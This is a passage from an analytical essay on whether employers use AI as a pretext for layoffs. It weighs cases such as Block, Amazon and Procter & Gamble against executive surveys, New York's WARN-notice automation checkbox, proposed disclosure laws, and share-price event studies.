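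Jassy's denial counts against the idea that executives always use AI as an excuse for layoffs. He had published an AI explanation himself four months earlier, but he rejected it. He may have been telling the truth, or he may have wanted to calm employees who feared for their jobs. In either case, Amazon saw some advantage in playing down AI's role.

Some of Amazon's critics suspect that it is dismissing people to pay for AI, which is doubtful because the savings would be small compared with its investments. The company planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, much of it in data centers and chips for AI. If we assume that each of the 30,000 jobs cost $250,000 a year, eliminating them would save $7.5 billion, or less than 4% of that amount. The savings might still help to reassure investors that managers were watching costs. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, has suggested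 that many companies use layoffs to free up resources for data centers or to relieve financial pressure, according to IBTimes UK's *Think AI Is Taking Your Job?* (2026).

The explanation that layoffs help fund AI spending fits better where the employer more or less says so. The Associated Press reported that Meta, which was about to lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, cited the need to offset certain investments. Meta was spending heavily on AI infrastructure and experts at the time. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, announced just under 4,000 job cuts on the same day it reported record quarterly revenue, and its chief executive wrote about having the discipline to keep shifting investment. Neither company's explanation implies that AI was doing the work of the people who lost their jobs.

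Spending on AI can also lead to layoffs later, because managers have to show that the money was well spent. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, October 2026) reported Ahuja's view that AI agents could start to appear on companies' organization charts. A manager under pressure to justify an expensive system may cut jobs before anyone has shown that the system can do the work.

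None of the four relations fits Amazon with much certainty. Jassy described anticipation in his June memo, but he described the October cuts as an ordinary reorganization. By Amazon's own account, it would have made these layoffs without AI. That account supports Kratsios's claim about cause but counts against his claim about motive.

### Procter & Gamble

Procter & Gamble has cited AI in explaining its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce, the people who make and ship its goods. Blumenfeld reported a reduction of 20% to 30%, which works out to between 5% and 9% of the workforce each year over the four years to 2030. The company could manage part of this by leaving jobs empty when people retire or resign. It was already shrinking before it made this plan. In June 2025 it announced that it would cut up to 7,000 office jobs over two years, about 15% of its non-manufacturing staff, in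 a restructuring that involved smaller teams and more automation.

Procter & Gamble's job cuts fit anticipation most closely, because most of the machines and software meant to do the work are not yet in place. Confidence in that judgment should be low, because factories have automated for generations without the kind of AI that now makes headlines, and a robot that stacks boxes may owe little to it. If the company would have bought the same robots anyway, "AI" is largely a new name for ordinary factory automation. It is also too early to know whether the company will have to rehire.

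### The overhiring argument

Marc Andreessen, the best-known proponent of the overhiring explanation, estimated that companies have at least 25% surplus staff. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) covers an interview in which he said that most companies are overstaffed by 50% and many by 75%. He offered no data for these numbers.

If a company hired far too many people, its workforce should have grown faster than its business. The companies' annual accounts allow a simple check, with approximate figures:

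| Company | Period | Growth in staff | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 2019–2025 | 170% | 450% (gross profit) |
| Salesforce | 2019–2024 | 55% | 120% |
| Amazon | 2019–2024 | 95% | 125% |
| Procter & Gamble | 2019–2025 | 12% | 25% |

Revenue grew faster than staff at all four companies. But US prices rose by roughly a quarter over these years, and after adjusting for inflation, staff grew slightly faster than revenue at Amazon and Procter & Gamble. Amazon's total is also a poor guide to its office staffing, because most of the people it added worked in warehouses and delivery, while the recent cuts were in corporate jobs. Block looks lean in the table partly because it had already cut about 3,000 jobs from its 2023 peak.

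The check therefore does not support the idea that these companies had grown far out of proportion, but it cannot rule out surplus staff in particular departments. Andreessen could also argue that large companies were already overstaffed in 2019, which a comparison with that year would not show.

He also argued that until December 2025, AI was "not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. Salesforce and Klarna are counterexamples, at least for routine customer service. The argument supports Block's case, because Dorsey says he and his colleagues changed their minds that same month. It doesn't apply to layoffs made in anticipation of what AI would be able to do.

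Andreessen's estimates would not always explain an entire layoff either. If a quarter of Block's 10,000 employees were surplus, as in his lowest estimate, overhiring would account for 2,500 of the 4,000 cuts and leave 1,500 for AI or something else. If half were surplus, as in his middle estimate, overhiring would account for all of them. He gave no way to choose between the two.

### Imitation and the convenient excuse

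IBTimes UK reported in June 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, instead saw mass layoffs as the result of companies copying one another for fear of missing out. This would explain why layoffs come in waves, and why companies with very different products give nearly the same explanation. Dorsey's letter could easily have encouraged this copying, because a board that reads that most companies are "late" may well ask its own chief executive why he hasn't made similar cuts.

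Companies might lay people off at around the same time because they are imitating each other, or because they have all just gained access to the same powerful tools. Evidence about the companies that followed would help distinguish these explanations. Imitators should cut by similar percentages regardless of what work their staff do, while companies responding to AI should cut most where AI can do most of the work. Imitation also fits poorly with Kratsios's claim. If a company lays people off only because a rival did, and the rival did so because of AI, the company would not have made the layoffs anyway.

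Sayash Kapoor's phrase "convenient excuse" comes closest to what Kratsios said. It reflects Kapoor's broader view, the subject of his interview with Inskeep, that AI will not lead to mass layoffs. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan have argued that a new technology changes work slowly, because redesigning jobs and procedures around it takes organizations much longer than inventing it. If an employer claims that a new tool replaced thousands of people within months, their argument implies that the cuts probably have another explanation. Salesforce's support desk is hard to reconcile with this argument. Block fits it better, since the company decided within weeks and by its own account got some things wrong.

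Sam Altman took a position between these skeptics and the companies, accepting both that AI washing happens and that some of the displacement was real. He gave no proportions, so his remark is little help in judging how often each happens.

### The executives' reply

Executives who blame AI answer that their remaining staff get the same work done. Ahuja made the most detailed case, telling Estrada, "I don't think this is about bloat." She said that Block's gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly the same while the company grew to 13,000 people. She said it then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

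Her best evidence is that Block's gross profit per employee stayed flat, when it should have fallen if the company had been hiring people who had nothing to do. A skeptic can reply that a software company should become more efficient as it grows, because it needs few extra staff to serve more customers. If it triples in size without becoming more efficient, it may have hired more people than it needed. Dorsey conceded that Block had overhired during the pandemic, partly because it ran separate organizations for Square and Cash App. He added that he had corrected this in 2024, and that overhiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a company that had expanded into lending and banking.

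The later rise in Block's gross profit per employee, from $1 million to $2 million, proves less than it seems to, because most of it comes from the layoff itself. Any company can raise this figure by dismissing employees. If Block had kept all its staff in 2026 and met its original target of 18% growth, the figure would have risen to about $1.2 million.

AI also doesn't explain most of the growth in gross profit. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, Block's quarterly gross profit rose by $561 million, and $384 million of that came from Financial Solutions, the division that includes Cash App's consumer loans. A company can lend much more money without hiring many more people, with or without AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) likewise credited lending for almost all of a 92% rise in adjusted operating income in the third quarter. That is probably an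 overstatement, because Block expected the February layoff to save $800 million to $900 million a year, and the quarterly share of that, over $200 million, is nearly half of the increase.

Block let 40% of its people go and its business kept growing, with gross profit up 22% in the third quarter. Andreessen would have predicted the same, since the company would do fine whether the people who left were surplus or AI had taken over their work. Good results after a layoff count against the view that the company cut too deeply, but they don't explain why it could operate with fewer people. Explaining that requires knowing who or what now does the work, which Salesforce can partly show for customer support.

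### How overhiring and AI can both cause a layoff

Andreessen and Ahuja can both be right about the same layoff, because a mass layoff also harms the company. Good employees leave, projects stall and those who remain lose trust in their managers. Dorsey gave this harm as his reason for making a single deep cut. He wrote, in a post quoted in eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*, that he "had two options: cut gradually over months or years" or act at once. A company that fears this harm will keep some surplus staff until the savings from cutting them are large enough to outweigh it.

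Suppose that Marlow, the invented software company, has 250 surplus employees from its hiring in 2021, and that AI has just made another 150 unnecessary. Its managers will carry out a mass layoff only if it removes at least 300 jobs. Neither group is large enough alone, but together they total 400, so Marlow goes ahead. Both the overhiring and AI were necessary for the layoff to happen.

By Kratsios's test, AI caused all 400 job losses at Marlow, because the company would not have made the layoff without it. Counting only the people whose work AI now does gives 150. By the same test, overhiring also caused all 400 losses, so the totals for the two causes add up to 800. Each loss is counted twice because both causes were necessary for the layoff, and there is no single correct way to divide the losses between them.

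If Marlow's managers were less reluctant and would make a layoff as small as 200 jobs, they would have dismissed the 250 surplus employees without AI. AI would then have increased the layoff by 150 jobs, and Kratsios would be right about the other 250. Block looks more like this version of Marlow, since it had made two rounds of about 1,000 cuts before Dorsey blamed AI. It evidently did not need AI to overcome its reluctance, so AI most likely affected the size of the cut.

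### The limits of famous cases

These companies are not a representative sample of employers that cite AI. Journalists wrote about Block because it dismissed nearly half its staff, its shares jumped, and Dorsey explained the layoff at unusual length. An employer that bought the same software and kept everybody would not attract that attention. Without such employers for comparison, nobody can tell how much of Block's layoff was due to the technology and how much to Dorsey's preference for small teams.

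The companies also choose which figures to publish. Block reported on code changes, where its AI was doing well, and the public has no comparable numbers for its lawyers or recruiters. Before the February announcement, Dorsey wrote his board a detailed note arguing for the layoff. A document like that could show how many of the 4,000 jobs the executives thought AI would cover and how many they had wanted to cut for years, but outsiders rarely see one.

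## What employers say in anonymous surveys and legal notices

If employers cite AI mainly because it sounds good, they should cite it less often in confidential surveys and legal notices than in public statements. Jack Dorsey knew that investors, reporters and his own staff would read his letter to shareholders explaining Block's layoff. A finance chief answering a central bank's confidential survey has no such audience, and a lawyer filling in a state layoff form worries more about legal trouble than about making the company look modern.

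Anonymous surveys and legal notices seem to support Kratsios's claim, but none of them compares an employer's public explanation with its private one for the same layoff. Around the end of 2025, about nine in ten executives told researchers that AI had not changed how many people they employed. More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in the first year after the state added a question about automation, and none cited automation as a cause. In a commercial survey, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasize AI because people receive it better than talk of money problems.

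### Where the 90% figure comes from

Tangermann (2026) reported on the technology site Futurism that over 90% of executives had seen no effect of AI on employment at their companies, and he contrasted this with companies' continued layoffs. His article, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, appeared on August 25, 2026, less than three weeks after Kratsios's remark made the news.

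The figure comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a February working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, asking how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected their businesses' number of employees over the past three years. Executives chose among five answers, from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.

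| Country | Firms reporting no effect on staff numbers | Average effect over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% |
| United States | 89% | −0.09% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% |

These answers deserve more trust than most survey results. In the United States and Britain, staff identified executives, telephoned them to confirm their position and company, and invited them to join a panel. Panel members are unpaid, so people have no financial reason to pose as executives. Members also have little to gain from trying to impress a central bank by talking about AI.

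But the answers came too early to test most of the explanations Kratsios doubted. The American answers all date from November 2025, three months before Block's layoff, and most of the job cuts that employers have blamed on AI came later.

The 90% figure also covers firms in general, most of which have probably never blamed AI for staff cuts. A building company's experience of no effect doesn't show whether Block or Salesforce told the truth. Kratsios's claim is about the firms that do blame AI, and the study doesn't separate them from the rest.

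The question's wording also matters, because an employer can honestly answer "no effect" even when AI was a real reason for a layoff. Suppose an executive at Marlow, the invented software company, answered the question after the 400 layoffs. If AI had taken over the support work, the honest answer would be a fall of more than 5%, since 400 is a tenth of Marlow's staff. If Marlow had blamed AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, the right answer would be "no effect". But the executive could reasonably give the same answer if Marlow had cut the jobs to pay for AI features in its product, because Marlow's own use of AI had not made anyone unnecessary. An executive who dismissed people because of what they expected AI to do the next year might answer either way.

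### Newer surveys by the Federal Reserve

In the most recent survey, in August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey how they had responded to AI over the previous six months. Among service firms that use AI, 4% had laid people off because of it, and no manufacturers had, according to *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Just over a third of these service firms had retrained workers, 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more.

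The 4% is small, but it was up from 1% a year earlier. The share of service firms using AI also rose over that year, from 40% to 61%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all service firms that had made AI layoffs rose from about 0.4% to 2.4%. A handful of answers could change figures this low, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The increase is still consistent with the rise in companies publicly citing AI for layoffs, and these firms answered anonymously.

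Companies also give their reasons for cutting jobs or leaving them empty in confidence, through the CFO Survey, a quarterly poll of finance chiefs run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The survey conducted between May 18 and June 5, 2026, recorded a jump in the number of firms laying people off. Of the firms that were laying people off or not filling open positions, 57.1% attributed this to uncertain demand, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026).

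In public, at about the same time, employers attributed more job cuts to AI than to market and economic conditions, according to Challenger's count for the first half of 2026. This contrast with the CFO Survey would be expected if companies talk about weak demand in private and AI in public, but it is only suggestive. The CFO Survey counts firms and includes unfilled jobs, while Challenger counts jobs and gives most weight to a few very large employers. A finance chief could also blame uncertain demand for one decision and AI for another.

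*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 finance executives, conducted around the end of 2025. On average, the executives rated improving production and getting more from each worker above cutting labor costs as reasons for buying AI. They reported that AI had a negligible effect on staff numbers in 2025 and expected almost none in 2026, although large companies expected it to reduce their staff by 0.8% that year.

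### Cuts made in expectation of AI

None of these surveys included a question for companies that had cut jobs about whether AI was already doing the work or managers only expected it to. The nearest substitute is to compare what executives have seen with what they expect. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, 26% of firms expected AI to lower their employment over the next three years, although fewer than 10% had seen any effect in the past three. American executives expected an average fall of 1.2%, compared with the 0.09% they had seen.

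Expectations on this scale give managers a reason to act early, as Marlow did when it dismissed its support staff before the new system worked. Managers can also act without dismissing anyone. The researchers asked some of the British executives who expected a fall how it would happen, and these executives expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people.

Executives have expected AI layoffs that most of their firms may never have made. In August 2025, 13% of service firms in the New York region expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, Campus Technology (2025) reported. When the New York Fed asked again a year later, 4% said they had done so in the previous six months. The second survey didn't cover the six months after the first, so some firms may have made their layoffs then. But if all 13% had made the layoffs they expected, and layoffs had continued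 at anything like that pace, the later figure should have been much higher.

When a company cuts jobs because it forecasts that AI will be able to do the work, its executives can truthfully both tell the press that AI was the reason and say in a survey that AI has not yet replaced anybody.

### How an average near zero can hide large layoffs

The small survey averages are consistent with the layoffs in the news, because the American workforce is very large and a few companies employ a great many people.

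The average effect that American executives reported, −0.09%, amounts to about 120,000 jobs. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) estimated that private firms would spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026, or $2,068 per employee, which implies about 135 million private-sector employees. Challenger counted 71,825 job cuts that employers attributed to AI from 2023 through 2025, so the effect that headlines reported as nothing is large enough to include all of them. The executives' estimate also reflects jobs that companies added or never filled, and it is too rough to confirm that AI caused those cuts, but it doesn't show that they had another cause either.

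The same layoffs can look tiny or substantial depending on who counts them. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 companies, 990 employ 100 people each and ten employ 10,000 each. Two of the ten large companies each cut 1,000 jobs because AI now does the work.

- 99.8% of companies report no effect.
- The average company's staff falls by 0.02%, because 998 zeros swamp two falls of 10%.
- The whole workforce of 199,000 shrinks by 1%, which is 50 times as much.

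Researchers can correct for this by giving large companies more weight, and Yotzov and colleagues did so in every country except Australia. Weighting does not help if the companies that made the cuts are missing from the sample. In the imaginary economy, a random sample of 100 companies would miss both shrinking companies about four times in five. The American panel gets about 1,000 answers a month, so it may include few of the dozens of large employers that have blamed AI for mass layoffs.

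The five-answer scale also understates the biggest cuts, because the researchers counted every fall of more than 5% as 7.5% when they calculated averages. Block cut 40% of its staff. If Block had been in the panel and blamed AI for the whole cut, the average would have included less than a fifth of it.

Spending on AI is just as uneven, which makes it more believable that its effects are uneven too. More than half the firms in the March 2026 survey by Barrero and colleagues expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI that year, which is less than a $20-a-month subscription for each worker would cost. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee. Companies that spend $200 per employee have little chance of replacing anyone, and the average includes many of them.

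The exception that Baslandze and colleagues found among large companies fits this pattern. A fall of 0.8% at a company with 50,000 employees is 400 jobs, enough for a news story. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a later column on the same survey, again described the effects on employment as small overall, with larger reductions mostly at larger firms. The layoffs that reporters write about are also at larger firms, so people can get opposite impressions from the news and the surveys even if neither source is wrong.

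### Hiring managers who admit to stressing AI

The most direct evidence about companies' motives for blaming AI comes from a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume.org, a website for writing résumés. *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*, an article from the New Jersey business association NJBIA, reports that 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints. Kratsios's phrase about the press is so close to this wording that he may have seen the survey, which was circulating by March 2026.

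An admission like this is useful evidence in principle, because people rarely confess to spin they didn't engage in, but it is unclear exactly what the managers admitted. In NJBIA's version, they prefer to cite AI rather than money, which a manager could do when both played a part. HR Tech Edge wrote that managers stress AI even when finances are the main cause, so AI could still be a lesser cause. Only *The Great Turnover* (2026), Resume.org's own report, describes financial constraints as the real reason, which would make the AI explanation false and fit the AI washing that Kratsios described.

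Other answers in the survey show how much this ambiguity matters. Only 9% of the managers said that AI had fully replaced some roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% said it had little or no effect on staffing. If the 59% who stress AI include everyone who saw some effect, only about 4% of all the managers stress AI after seeing little or none. If they include everyone who saw little or no effect, that figure is 45%. Both extremes fit the published percentages, so the survey could mean that many managers invent the AI explanation or, almost as easily, that they choose the more flattering of two true reasons.

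The headline also attributed the hiring managers' answers to "companies," but hiring managers explain decisions to their teams or to job applicants, and usually have no part in writing the announcements that reach the press. Some of the 1,000 may also work for companies that have made no layoffs. The 59% includes explanations for hiring freezes, so it isn't the share of layoffs that companies falsely blame on AI.

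Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys aimed at a particular group, such as executives, can attract large numbers of impostors. They cite a 2017 study by Chandler and Paolacci that found shares as high as 80%. People who want the payment learn which answers qualify them for the survey. The methodology note of a similar survey, *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, illustrates the usual checks. Respondents had to be at least 25, with a degree, a household income of $75,000 and a managerial job. The results relied on what respondents reported about themselves, whereas central bank staff telephone the company.

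Respondents who only posed as hiring managers could have skewed Resume.org's result in either direction. If half the respondents were impostors and 70% of them agreed with the statement, since people in a hurry tend to agree, the figure for real managers would be 48%. If the impostors had instead split evenly between yes and no, it would be 68%. The usual margin of error for 1,000 people, about three percentage points, does not account for impostors.

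Resume.org's results also change with the question. In September 2025, *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026* (2025) reported that 55% of companies planning or making layoffs cited economic uncertainty, the leading reason, and 35% cited AI adoption. In the later survey, when managers named a main reason for layoffs in 2026, AI or automation tied with reorganization at 17%, just ahead of budget constraints at 15%. Respondents cite each reason more often when they can name several, but the two surveys still give very different impressions of AI's importance.

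The survey is reasonable evidence that many managers see AI as the more welcome explanation for layoffs, because even a poor sample would be unlikely to produce this result if nobody thought so. It is weak evidence for the 59% figure, and even weaker evidence of how often the explanation is false.

### New York's checkbox

Unlike an anonymous survey, a layoff notice must name the employer. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and some state laws require larger employers to file a notice before a large layoff so that workers and local officials can prepare.

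New York's layoff notice rules cover smaller employers and smaller layoffs than the federal rules do. They apply to employers with 50 or more full-time employees, according to *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, an article from SHRM, an association for human resources staff. These employers must file a notice if they plan to lay off 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workforce at one location. The federal thresholds are 100 employees and layoffs of 50 at a single site. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that New York employers usually have to give 90 days' notice.

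In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labor department to find out how much technology was contributing to layoffs. Since March 2025, employers have had to state on their legal layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Those that say it did must name the technology.

A little more than a year later, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the AI box, according to the National Law Review. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, still reported no New York notices citing AI on December 3, 2026. But Giella wrote of "the year since" the change, when more than 20 months had passed, so may have been repeating the count from the spring. The count of zero is well supported for the first year but less certain for the rest of 2026, when employers blamed AI far more often.

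In 2025 employers publicly blamed AI for 4.5% of announced job cuts. If the same share of the 160 companies had ticked the AI box on the form, there would have been about seven, but none did. This estimate is rough, because 4.5% is a share of jobs and a few large employers account for much of it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result unless the true rate was very low. If each company had a 2% chance of ticking the box, all 160 would leave it blank only about 4% of the time.

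A blank box contradicts a company's public explanation only if the company blamed AI for the same layoff. Amazon filed notices for office staff in New York in the autumn of 2025, but Andy Jassy publicly denied that AI was behind those cuts, so a blank box is consistent with his statement.

### Why nobody ticked the box

The blank forms support Kratsios if employers told the state the truth and gave everyone else a more attractive explanation. They may have, since people generally take more care over a statement to a government agency than over a press release, and a lawyer may refuse to sign a claim that a chief executive was happy to make on a podcast.

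Companies may instead be interpreting the question narrowly. When Hochul first proposed the change, the employment law firm Littler noted in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that she had given no guidance on how employers should present the information. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb was still complaining in December 2026, when he told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

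An employer could defend leaving the box blank in three of Marlow's four histories. If the AI system had taken over the support work, Marlow should tick the box. If managers only expected it to, a lawyer could argue that technology that does not yet work has not contributed to anything. If Marlow cut sales staff to pay for AI engineers, it did not automate those jobs. If AI was just a label, Marlow should leave the box blank, and this is the only case in which Kratsios would be right that AI had nothing to do with the layoff.

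Companies also have reasons to leave the box blank even when they should tick it. An employer that ticks it must name a product, and may be the first in the state to do so. According to *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a summary of a WIRED article, saying that AI has replaced workers can harm a company's reputation. Many other employers leave the box blank, so a company that does so doesn't stand out.

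The New York Fed's survey suggests that the form misses some cases. In the survey, 4% of AI-using service firms in much the same region said in confidence that they had laid people off because of AI. Some of these firms will have been too small to file a notice, and others may have dismissed only a few people. Most of the layoffs also came after the first year of notices ended. Still, the survey makes it hard to take the forms literally, since that would mean automation never contributes to a layoff in New York.

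The narrow reading is therefore at least part of the answer, and the forms are weak evidence that companies lied in public. They are more useful as evidence of motive, where they raise a difficulty for Kratsios. Reporters read WARN notices and have written about this checkbox. If the AI explanation reliably brought companies good press, at least a few should have been glad to check the box. It seems more likely that executives like the explanation when they can surround it with talk of smaller teams and better tools, and dislike it as a bare statement that a machine contributed to someone losing their job.

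### Laws that would require more reporting

Other states are trying to get better answers. California's governor signed a law on September 30, 2026 that requires employers to disclose in their notices when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a summary every quarter. Connecticut has required employers' WARN notices to address the role of AI since October 2026.

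New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The annual reports could capture jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled, and surveys find more of AI's effect there than in layoffs.

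Congress has not created a national reporting requirement. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on November 5, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would have to count layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. The department would then publish the results (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

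Members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives in June 2026, and in early December Giella still described the proposal as a bill. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills on AI and the labor market that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

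A federal report would cover more employers than New York's form and record hiring as well as firing. It would still depend on each company's judgment of which layoffs are "due to AI". A company that cut jobs in expectation of AI, or to pay for it, would face the same doubts as Marlow's lawyer. Regulators could reduce those doubts by asking for facts that an employer can't easily reinterpret, such as which tasks the dismissed workers did, which system or person does them now, and when the system came into use.

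## Whether share prices reward the AI explanation

An employer gains nothing by ticking New York's automation box, but investors could reward the same explanation by bidding up the company's shares. Peter Diamandis suggested something similar when he told Kratsios that shares rise if a company earns more revenue with fewer people. But he was talking about results, which a layoff can improve whatever reason the company gives. The claim about motive depends on whether investors would react better to the same layoff if the company blamed AI than if it blamed weak sales or its own overhiring.

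### What investors learn from the stated reason

A share is a claim on future profits, so a layoff should move the share price only if it changes the profits investors expect. A company may be cutting jobs because customers are buying less, which is bad for profits, or because it has found a way to do the same work with fewer people, which is good for them. Investors often can't tell which from the layoff alone, so they look to the company's explanation, and citing AI suggests that the company needs fewer people to do the same work.

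Economists call such a clue a signal. Investors learn something from it only if efficient companies give it more often than companies in trouble do, so it loses value as more troubled companies copy it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all companies making cuts have become more efficient, and that all of those cite AI. If one in five of the others also cites AI, then 60 of every 100 companies making cuts give this explanation, and 50 of those 60 are efficient. An investor who hears it can therefore be 83% sure that the company is efficient. If all the others cite AI too, the chance falls to 50%, the same as before the investor heard the explanation.

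To extend the illustration to share prices, suppose a company's share price rises 4% when investors are certain a layoff reflects efficiency and falls 4% when they are certain it reflects trouble.

| Share of the other companies that cite AI | Chance that a company citing AI is efficient | Price change if a company cites AI | Price change if it admits trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | +4% | −4% |
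| One in five | 83% | +2.7% | −4% |
| Half | 67% | +1.3% | −4% |
| All | 50% | 0% | −4% |

When every company blames layoffs on AI, the explanation no longer raises anyone's share price. But a company in trouble still does better by blaming AI, because admitting the trouble would lower its share price by 4%. So companies can have a strong incentive to blame AI even if their share prices stay flat when they do. Measuring that incentive would require knowing how investors would have reacted to a different explanation of the same layoff.

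Real investors can also read a listed company's quarterly accounts, so a company whose sales are collapsing can't pass the problem off as efficiency for long. The AI explanation probably helps most when the accounts are ambiguous, for example when sales are growing but the company hired too many people. It also carries little legal risk. The law forbids companies to mislead investors, but nobody could prove false a remark as vague as the one in Workday's layoff email about companies everywhere reimagining work.

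### How researchers measure the reaction

Finance researchers use a method called an event study. They compare a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected given what the whole market did, and call the difference the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

In this formula, β is how strongly the share price usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily change when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from trading before the announcement. Suppose a company's shares rise 6% on the day it announces a layoff, while the market rises 1%. If β is 1.2 and α is 0, the abnormal return is 6% − (0% + 1.2 × 1%) = 4.8%.

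This calculation removes the market's movement but not the effect of other news about the company, and companies often announce layoffs around the time they publish results. *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (Farber and Hallock, 2008), the largest of the older studies, covers 4,273 announcements by large US companies reported in *The Wall Street Journal* from 1970 to 1999. It adds up each company's abnormal returns over three days, from the day before the *Journal*'s report to the day after. Announcements within ten days of an earnings report had an average abnormal return of −0.02%, while the rest averaged −0.48%. A study limited to layoffs announced close to earnings reports would therefore have found almost no average reaction from investors.

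Reactions also vary widely between companies. In the 1990s, the standard deviation of the three-day returns was 5.3 percentage points, so a 5% rise or fall after a layoff was not unusual. With that much variation, detecting an average reaction of one percentage point with reasonable confidence requires more than 100 announcements. One company's share price therefore can't show how investors usually respond to the AI explanation.

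### How investors reacted to layoffs before AI

Investors in the late twentieth century reacted differently to layoffs depending on the reason a company gave. *Layoff Announcements* (Palmon, Sun and Tang, 1997) found positive abnormal returns for firms that cited efficiency and negative ones for firms that cited falling demand. *Layoffs, shareholders' wealth, and corporate performance* (Chen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2001) found that the average reaction was negative, and worst when companies blamed declining demand. It also found that profit margins improved after layoffs, but found no evidence that total employment at these companies was lower over the next three years.

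The average reaction in most of this research was slightly negative. *Market Reactions, Characteristics, and the Effectiveness of Corporate Layoffs* (Elayan, Swales and colleagues, 1998) took this as a sign that investors usually think a company laying off workers has shrinking opportunities. It also found stronger reactions to layoffs that were large, permanent and unexpected. *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, says reactions vary widely because a large layoff may mean either that a company is seeking efficiency or that it is in financial trouble.

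These results make it reasonable for an executive to avoid blaming weak demand, but they don't prove that the stated reason affects the share price. Most companies that say demand is falling are right, and investors may be reacting to the fall in demand rather than to the statement. If such a company cited efficiency instead, investors might not believe it. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare companies in the same condition that gave different reasons for layoffs.

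Farber and Hallock also found that the average share-price reaction to layoffs became milder over time, from −0.59% in the 1970s to −0.24% in the 1980s and −0.06% in the 1990s, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no reaction. Over the same decades, companies cited weak demand less often and reorganization more often, but the stated reason, the industry and other features of each layoff explained almost none of the change in reaction. Investors' general attitude toward layoffs seems to have shifted, and it could have shifted again since 1999. The studies are therefore more useful as history than as a guide to 2026, though they do provide a baseline, since an ordinary layoff in the 1990s left the average share price about where it was.

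### Block's jump in February 2026

Block's shares rose 24% after Jack Dorsey announced that the company would cut more than 4,000 jobs, according to Deerfield Green's online article *The layoff story we're telling vs the one that's true*. The article presents the jump as part of a pattern in which companies invoke AI and investors reward them. The 24% appears to be the first jump, in evening trading after Block published its letter to shareholders, while an event study would normally use closing prices. Even so, a plausible market-wide move could explain at most a small part of a rise that large.

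In the letter announcing the layoff, however, Block also reported strong results for 2025 and set a target of 18% growth in gross profit for 2026. Good results and a confident forecast can raise a share price by several percent without any layoff.

The savings from the layoff could also explain most of the jump. An investor who values lasting savings at ten times their yearly amount would consider Block's expected $800 million to $900 million a year worth $8 billion to $9 billion, before tax and severance pay. Block was worth a little over $30 billion before the announcement, so a 24% rise added between $7 billion and $8 billion. Investors could therefore have paid the higher price whether they thought AI had made the 4,000 people unnecessary or agreed with Marc Andreessen that Block had never needed them.

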